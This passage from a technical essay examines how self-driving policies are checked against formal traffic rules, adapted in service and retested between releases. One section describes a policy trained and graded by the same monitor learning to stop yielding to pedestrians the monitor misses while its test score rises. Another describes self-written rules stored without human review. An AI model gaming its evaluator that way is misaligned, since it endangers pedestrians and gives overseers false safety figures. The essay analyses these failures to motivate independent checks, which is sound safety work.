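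Qi and colleagues, who tested their policies in three simulated traffic scenarios, discount later dangers because human drivers pay more attention to dangers that are close in time. However, a collision does the same harm whether it happens in one second or three. Discounting a later collision is reasonable only if the car can still change its plan to avoid it, and a car halfway past a van may not have room to do so.

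### A missed pedestrian

Even a well-chosen formula depends on its predicates. A simple yielding rule is

$$\mathsf G(\text{pedestrian on crossing}\Rightarrow\text{yield}).$$

If the detector misses the pedestrian, the formula's condition evaluates to false, so the formula counts as satisfied. The car may then drive across the pedestrian's path without the monitor reporting a violation.

Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 pedestrians at crossings and its detector misses 2% of them for the whole encounter. The policy yields to none of the 200 missed pedestrians and fails to yield to 1% of the other 9,800. Training on the monitor's reports then reduces that 1% to 0.1%.

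| | Violations reported | Actual violations |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 98 | 298 |
| After training | 10 | 210 |

The monitor shows a reduction of about 90%, but actual violations fall by only 30%. Further training on the same reports can remove at most ten more.

Repeated images reduce the chance of missing a pedestrian less than they would if errors were independent, because the same cause often affects all the images, for example when a parked van hides the person or the street is dark. If a detector missed a pedestrian in each image independently with a probability of 10%, it would miss the person in five images in a row only once in 100,000 encounters. The actual rate can be much higher, so engineers need to measure the miss rate per encounter rather than per image.

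Robustness is calculated from the measured margins by taking minimums and maximums and changing signs, none of which can increase the largest error. If every margin is accurate to within 1 m, the robustness of the whole formula is too, so a measured value above 1 m shows that the car obeyed the rule. This bound doesn't apply when perception misses a pedestrian, because there is then no measured distance to use.

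Manas and colleagues describe two partial remedies. Conformal prediction gives each object a set of possible labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. To be cautious, a monitor could apply the yielding rule whenever "pedestrian" is in the set, but this works only if the detector has found the object. Knowledge-based entity prediction uses the rest of the scene to infer what the sensors may have missed. On recorded driving data, its top prediction was correct in 87% of cases. A prediction that a person is probably present can be a reason to slow down, but it does not by itself give the person's location.

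### Training and grading with the same evaluator

The problem gets worse when the same monitor supplies both the reward and the test score. An end-to-end policy processes the camera images in its own way, so it may at first yield to some pedestrians that the monitor's detector misses. If the reward also favours speed, the policy loses reward for slowing down in these scenes and gains none for yielding. Training can then teach it to stop yielding to these pedestrians while its test score goes up.

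An independent check needs another source of information about the scene. Reviewing the reported violations would not reveal the missed pedestrians, because they are all in drives where the monitor reported no violation. Suppose the 10,000 encounters came from a million passes over crossings. The 200 missed pedestrians are then spread over 990,200 passes in which the yielding rule was inactive, and a reviewer who watched 10,000 of these at random would find about two. A more efficient review would select passes where a lidar sensor or roadside camera detected a person and the monitor did not. Later images from the same drive can also help, because they may show someone who was hidden a second earlier.

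The formula also needs a separate check, since perfect sensors would not correct a misreading of the law. A second team could write its own formula from the legal text without seeing the first, and lawyers could then examine the drives on which the two formulas give different results. With the two safe-distance rules above, these would include every drive in which the car took between 2 and 3 seconds to restore the gap. Collisions and emergency braking by other drivers are also useful evidence, because they do not depend on either formula.

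### Rules that the system writes

No fixed set of rules covers everything a vehicle will meet, so one option is to let the system add new ones. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for robots that handle objects on a table. The rules are written in ordinary sentences rather than temporal logic, and the robot keeps them in a "Constraint Space" that grows during use.

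For each task, a small network selects the rules that apply, and a model that takes images and text as input plans the robot's actions. A second model, the Safety Inspector, either passes the plan or returns a corrected plan with a full list of the rules that should have applied. The planner tries again with that list, and after three failed inspections the robot calls for human help. If a reviewer model then approves the correction, the system adds any new rules to the set and uses the correction to retrain both the selection network and the Inspector.

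In tests on 30 unseen scenes, the best Inspector judged 97.7% of plans correctly and reconstructed 98.1% of the missing rules, but its complete correction matched the expected one in only 67.1% of the failures it recognized. Selecting rules was harder, and a rule offers little protection if the system does not select it when it is needed. On 150 new combinations of task and scene, the network found 37.5% of the applicable rules, compared with 24.3% for a search by similarity of meaning.

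Wu and colleagues also let the system adapt over 50 scenes, in five groups of ten. People judged the final plan both safe and complete in 3, 4, 2, 2 and 5 scenes of the successive groups. The team attributes the dips to differences in difficulty. With ten scenes per group, the rise from 3 to 5 could easily be due to chance.

GPT-5.5, a language model from OpenAI, describes the scene, plans the actions and reviews the corrections. If it misses a hazard when planning, it may miss the same hazard when reviewing. It also reviews each correction only in the scene that produced it, but the resulting rule is then available in every later scene. People checked the final plans in the experiment, but the procedure does not require anyone to check a new rule before the system stores it. The update only adds rules, so a bad rule stays in the set, and at best the system can learn not to select it.

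For a car, this would not be enough. Suppose that after a near miss with an opening door, the system writes "stay at least 1.5 m away from parked vehicles". The rule is sensible on a wide road, but on a narrow street with a solid line it would leave the car stuck behind the first parked van, unless someone had decided whether the rule ranks above or below staying in lane. The person who decides should not depend on the model that wrote the rule. They would need to confirm what the rule's formula means, run it on recorded drives to see where it applies and which existing rules it contradicts, and rank it among those rules. This review takes longer than a drive, so a rule written on one drive should take effect only on a later one.

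## Whether the policy should change while vehicles are in service

The same question of timing applies to the network. It can change during a drive, between drives or only with a new software release.

One reason to change the policy while vehicles are in service is that traffic differs between places and seasons. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained an existing driving network only on recordings from Boston, then ran it on recordings from Singapore, where people drive on the left. In Boston, 0.01% of its planned paths led to a collision, compared with between 0.10% and 0.51% in three districts of Singapore.

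A frozen policy also repeats its mistakes. Suppose a fleet of 100 cars drives 5 million km a year, and its policy mishandles a scene that occurs once per million km. The fleet will make that mistake about five times a year until someone changes the software.

One argument against changing the policy in service is that an update can damage good behaviour. Guan and Li, for example, retrained a whole network and created more failures than they repaired. Updates can also leave the cars in a fleet running different policies. If each of the 100 cars changed its own policy every night, there would be 36,500 versions in a year, each driven for about 137 km, which is far too little to establish a low violation rate. After a crash, investigators would need the exact weights the car was using at the time. Any evidence that supported the original approval would be about a network that none of the cars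 still used.

Rare events are a weaker argument than fog for letting each car learn by itself. A single car in this fleet meets the difficult scene about once in 20 years, so the manufacturer has to pool recordings from many cars to learn from it, and can then test one new version for all of them. In fog, every image contains information about the fog, so a car could in principle adapt within seconds.

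### Updates during a drive

Test-time adaptation uses unlabelled inputs to change a network while it is in use. P²-TTA, a method by Fang and colleagues, adjusts only some of the parameters that rescale and shift signals inside the network. The paper reports that these are 0.11% of all parameters on average, but its own counts give about 0.011%, because the ratios in its table are per thousand. An update takes 19.9 milliseconds on average, and 47.2 milliseconds for the slowest of the six networks measured.

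Each update tries to reduce

$$\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}H\big(q_i(\theta)\big)}_{\text{uncertain perception}}+\lambda\underbrace{\big\lVert\hat p_t(\theta)-p_t\big\rVert^2}_{\text{error in predicted position}},\qquad H(q)=-q\log q-(1-q)\log(1-q).$$

Here $q_i$ is the network's confidence in one of its perceptual outputs, such as "this object is a pedestrian". The entropy $H$ is about 0.67 at a confidence of 60% and 0.20 at 95%. Reducing it pushes the confidence towards 0% or 100%, which can make the network more certain of a wrong answer. If the network is 40% confident that a pedestrian in fog is a pedestrian, lowering that confidence to 5% reduces the entropy as much as raising a confidence of 60% to 95%.

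The second term therefore uses the car's motion. The program runs the network again on the previous image and compares the network's prediction of the car's current position, $\hat p_t$, with the measured position, $p_t$. Neither term requires a label or the future path.

Two safeguards limit the change. The program first clips every adjusted parameter to within 0.005 of a running average of its earlier values. It then keeps the update only if the new parameters predict the present position from the previous image better than the old ones did. In a test with severe camera noise on the network UniAD, the collision rate was 0.95% without adaptation and 0.72% with the full method. When Fang and colleagues removed the second safeguard, the rate was 0.96%, so adaptation no longer helped.

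The rejection test is still weak because it uses the same image that produced the update. It shows that the step reduced the error on that image, but not that the network has improved on others. For this reason, Thomas and colleagues kept separate data to test new policies.

The clipping also lets the parameters drift slowly, because the running average follows them. After each update, the average moves a fifth of the way towards the new value, or up to 0.001. If every update pushed a parameter in the same direction, it could move by about 0.04 in 35 updates and by about 1 in 1,000. These parameters often start training at 1, so a change of 1 would be very large. Fang and colleagues did not test adaptation over a long drive, since they reset the parameters after each recorded scene and their results within scenes cover only the first 35 images.

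### How much the adaptation helped

The study reports three kinds of test with severe camera noise. "Recovered" means the share of the damage from the noise that adaptation undid.

| Test | What determines the car's motion | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes recordings | The recorded human driver | 36.4% of lost path accuracy and 30.0% of added collisions recovered |
| NAVSIM | One plan by the network, while other road users do not react | 9.3% of the lost driving score recovered |
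| Bench2Drive simulator | The network, throughout the drive | Driving score 5.7 points higher |

Some of these averages make the gains look larger than they are. One of the six networks on nuScenes recovered 94.8% of its lost accuracy, but the noise had increased its error by only about 2 cm. The other five recovered 24.7% on average. On NAVSIM, noise lowered the composite score by an average of 8.8 points out of 100, and adaptation restored about 0.5 points. Each NAVSIM sample allowed only one update, which may partly explain the small gain.

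The nuScenes figures have a more serious limitation, because a small distance from a recorded path is limited evidence of safe driving, as Guan and colleagues argue in their survey. When Fang and colleagues adapted UniAD using only the position term with both safeguards, its paths came closer to the recorded ones, but its collision rate rose from 0.95% to 0.99%.

The recordings also contain information that the method would lack on the road. The measured position $p_t$ shows where a human driver took the car, so the position term trains the network to match that driver. Once the network controls the car, $p_t$ mostly shows where the network's own plan took it. If the car follows a bad plan accurately, the error is almost zero and the position term does little to correct the network.

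Only the Bench2Drive tests remove this help. Five networks drove ten routes each, and the number of routes with a collision fell from 33 to 28 out of 50. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and when several configurations were available, the study reports the one that scored highest after adaptation.

Positioning errors can also make the update less effective or even harmful. With errors of about 1 m in position and 2° in heading, plus blurred images, UniAD recovered 57.5% of its lost path accuracy. With errors of 2 m and 5°, it recovered only 3.9%, and with 4 m and 10°, its accuracy became slightly worse. On clean images, adaptation reduced collisions by an average of 3.4% across five networks.

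### What a specification would add

P²-TTA uses no formal specification. Its rejection test measures whether new parameters would have predicted the car's position, and a specification could measure whether they would have planned a lawful path. Suppose the car stores a set of scenes with labels that people have checked. A program could plan a path in each scene with the old parameters $\theta$ and the proposed ones $\hat\theta$, and accept the update only if, for every rule $i$ and scene $j$,

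$$\rho_i(\hat\theta,j)\ \ge\ \min\big(\rho_i(\theta,j),\,m_i\big),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the robustness of the planned path and $m_i$ is a margin that engineers consider comfortable.

If the margin for following distance is 2 m, an update may reduce the spare distance in a scene from 4.6 m to 3 m, but not from 1.6 m to 0.5 m. It also may not increase a shortfall from 1.4 m to 1.5 m. Small losses can't accumulate below the margin, because each accepted update becomes the baseline for the next. The test applies to each rule separately.

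Such a test would take too long to run after every image. If planning in one scene takes 50 milliseconds, 1,000 scenes take 50 seconds. The car could test a batch of changes in the background and drive with the last accepted version until the test finishes.

Testing an update on stored scenes helps protect earlier behaviour, but most of those scenes will not resemble the fog that prompted the update. To test the new parameters in fog, the monitor must know where the pedestrians are, and it may depend on the same degraded images as the policy. A specification is therefore more useful for detecting what an update has broken than for confirming that it has solved the new problem.

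### Updates between drives

A parked car has hours for such tests, and its software can use recordings of whole drives, including what happened after each decision. Guan and Li's gated correction could suit this period because it leaves the original network frozen, so engineers can switch the correction off and restore the original behaviour exactly. However, they trained it in simulation, not overnight in a car.

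One of their test scenes shows that a small correction may be enough to prevent a collision. The car approaches a red light at 7.7 m/s while another vehicle moves in from the side, then stops to let the car pass. Under the original policy, the car keeps slowing for the light, the other vehicle sets off again, and they collide after 14.1 seconds. The correction consists of three short interventions totalling 2.1 seconds, which raise the car's speed from 7.3 to 8.2 m/s. The car passes with 0.53 m to spare. When Guan and Li removed either of the first two interventions, the car crashed.

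The correction avoids this collision by accelerating towards a red light. In the study, a scenario is unsafe if the car collides or leaves the drivable area, so the repair rate does not account for red-light violations. A monitor with a red-light rule would flag the drive for review. The manoeuvre might still be right if avoiding collisions strictly outranks the other rules, but somebody should decide that before the correction goes into service.

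In the 1,464 scenarios that the original policy handled safely, the correction was active 1.2% of the time, and the average scores for comfort, efficiency and compliance changed by less than half a point, but 13 scenarios became unsafe. If a new correction each month caused the same proportion of failures and nobody caught them, about 10% of the originally safe scenarios would be unsafe after a year. Each new correction therefore needs a regression test, which checks old scenarios for new failures, even if the gate keeps the harm from any single correction small.

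### From one release to the next

Between releases, a manufacturer can use a program to search a simulator for situations that the current policy handles badly. The manufacturer then trains the policy further on those situations, and engineers test the result on old and new scenarios before releasing it.

In *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms*, Dagdanov, Durmus and Ure (2022) automated the search and retraining for a car following another on a straight motorway. Four numbers define a scenario: the two cars' initial speeds, the gap between them, and the lead car's target speed. After 300,000 training steps, a search program runs 8,192 simulations to find scenarios with a low time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. The program treats the policy as a black box and needs only the outcome of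 each simulation.

The program adds these scenarios to a library. In the next round, half of the training drives start from random conditions and half from the library, with recent searches weighted more heavily. After three searches, for example, the oldest supplies about 8% of all drives, the next 17% and the newest 25%. The random half helps keep the policy from specializing in emergencies.

The choice of search method had a large effect. After three rounds of retraining, Dagdanov and colleagues tested each policy on 1,000 dangerous scenarios.

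| Search method used during training | Collisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Regular grid | 328 |
| Random sampling | 182 |
| Bayesian optimization | 137 |
| Cross-entropy search | 105 |
| Adaptive multilevel splitting | 27 |

Adaptive multilevel splitting finds rare events in stages. At each stage, the program selects the most dangerous scenarios and generates new ones from them. If it selects the worst tenth each time, after three stages it reaches scenarios that random sampling would produce about once in 1,000 tries.

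The test scenarios came from the last three search methods in the table, which may have favoured the policies trained with those methods. A simple hand-written car-following formula had no collisions in the same 1,000 scenarios, although its average time to collision was lower. The cycle therefore improved a learned policy considerably, but the policy was still less reliable than the existing formula at this narrow task.

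The search also used no formal rule, and time to collision can miss violations. Two cars travelling 5 m apart at 20 m/s never collide if neither changes speed, so their time to collision is infinite. The RSS rule from the first section requires a gap of about 40.4 m, so the robustness is −35.4 m. If the search minimized robustness instead, it would find this kind of tailgating. Any negative value would also show which rule the policy had broken.

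### Retraining on scenarios from a specification

The later paper *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) creates the difficult scenarios from signal temporal logic specifications that describe both an attack and an acceptable response. For a cut-in, some clauses require another vehicle to enter the car's lane dangerously close to it, and others require the car to avoid a collision and restore a safe distance.

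Each clause specifies which vehicle the program may move to satisfy it. The program first changes the other vehicle's path while the car keeps its original path. It then calculates the car's response, which may begin no sooner than 0.6 seconds after the attack becomes observable. When the clauses did not restrict which vehicle could move, the share of valid scenarios fell from 71% to 1%, because the easiest way to keep the car safe was to cancel the attack.

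A monitor then checks the finished scenario against the same specification. Of the 204 scenarios it accepted in the main comparison, 203 also passed independent checks. The calculated response can serve as a training example, so the method supplies a correction along with the dangerous situation.

Zeng and colleagues continued training a learned planner on a mix of one-ninth these examples and eight-ninths its original training data. They tested it on 616 critical scenarios and on 559 harmless versions of the same scenes. The table gives the failure rates and the change in distance travelled as a share of the recorded driver's distance. A failure is a collision for which the car is at fault or a departure from the drivable area.

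| Added training examples | Critical scenes | Harmless scenes | Change in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 5.4% | – |
| Unchanged scenes | 40.5% | 4.9% | +1.3 points |
| Specification | 34.0% | 3.3% | −1.1 points |
| Specification with 1.5 s headway | 26.7% | 1.8% | −3.7 points |
| The same, with harder braking scenes | 24.2% | 1.8% | −4.2 points |
| Hand-weighted objective with 1.5 s headway | 21.7% | 1.6% | −4.5 points |

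The critical scenarios were ones that the original planner, or the planner trained without additions, had failed or nearly failed. This selection exaggerates the gain over training without additions but does not affect comparisons between the additions.

Most of the improvement came from one clause, which requires the car to stay at least 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, or 30 m at 20 m/s. Engineers can read the 1.5-second minimum, question it and see its drawback, which is that the planner made less progress in harmless traffic.

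The hand-weighted objective led to fewer failures than the specification, so the results do not show that specifications train better planners. However, independent checks first had to filter out the weighted objective's invalid scenarios, which made up 43% of its scenarios in the main comparison. The specification's main advantage was that it showed which scenarios were usable.

More training data can also make a planner worse. Adding 101 valid scenarios from another generator raised the failure rate in critical scenes from 36.8% to 45.0%, and in harmless ones from 5.4% to 5.9%. A manufacturer that retrained on new violations and released the new planner without a regression test could cause more collisions.

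Whether a policy passes a regression test also depends on the test's difficulty. The program makes the smallest change that satisfies the specification, so its default scenes with a braking lead vehicle were mild. The median scene required the car to brake at only 0.5 m/s². A stricter clause raised this to 2.0 m/s², and another learned planner's failure rate on the same recorded scenes rose from 13% to 42%. Release test results should therefore include the severity of the scenarios as well as the number the policy passed.

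Other recent work repeats the cycle but chooses scenarios differently. *SPHINX* (2026) explains why a policy failed, then generates scenarios aimed at that weakness, keeps those that the simulator can run, and retrains on them together with the original data. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) retests the policy after each round and uses the new failures to guide the next scenarios.

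A search finds only the kinds of danger that someone has described. Zeng and colleagues produced valid scenarios for 11 types of pre-crash situation, which account for 46.9% of crashes in the US classification they used. Reports from vehicles in service can reveal other kinds, even if the policy in those vehicles does not change. The manufacturer can write a new specification based on an unexpected near miss, search for variations of that near miss and include the results in the next release.

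### What an approval could cover

An approval authority could examine each version of the policy separately. This suits a fleet that receives a few releases a year, because the authority and the manufacturer can refer to the same network, tests and list of known failures, but it would not work if each car changed its own policy overnight.

The authority could instead approve a range of permitted changes. This would require a fixed starting point, unlike the moving average in P²-TTA, and evidence about every network in the range. P²-TTA can adjust 30,208 parameters in UniAD. Testing every combination of only their highest and lowest permitted values would involve $2^{30208}$ networks, so tests alone could not cover the range.

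Approving the update process would avoid this problem, but evidence of its reliability would accumulate slowly. As with 20 successful test drives, 20 consecutive releases without new violations would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%. This calculation also assumes the releases are independent and comparable, which is doubtful when one release changes a few planner settings and the next replaces the whole network.

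Another option is to approve a safety filter, such as a shield, and let the policy change while the filter stays fixed. The proof for a sound shield would still hold after an update, as long as the update cannot alter the shield or the perception it uses. P²-TTA changes perception as well as planning, so it would not meet this condition if the shield relied on the same network.

Even with separate perception, the approval would cover only the rules in the filter and the traffic in its model. An update could still make the car hesitate at junctions or rely on the filter more often. The manufacturer would therefore need limits on both, such as a maximum number of interventions per 1,000 km, and the car would have to return to the last approved policy when it exceeded them.
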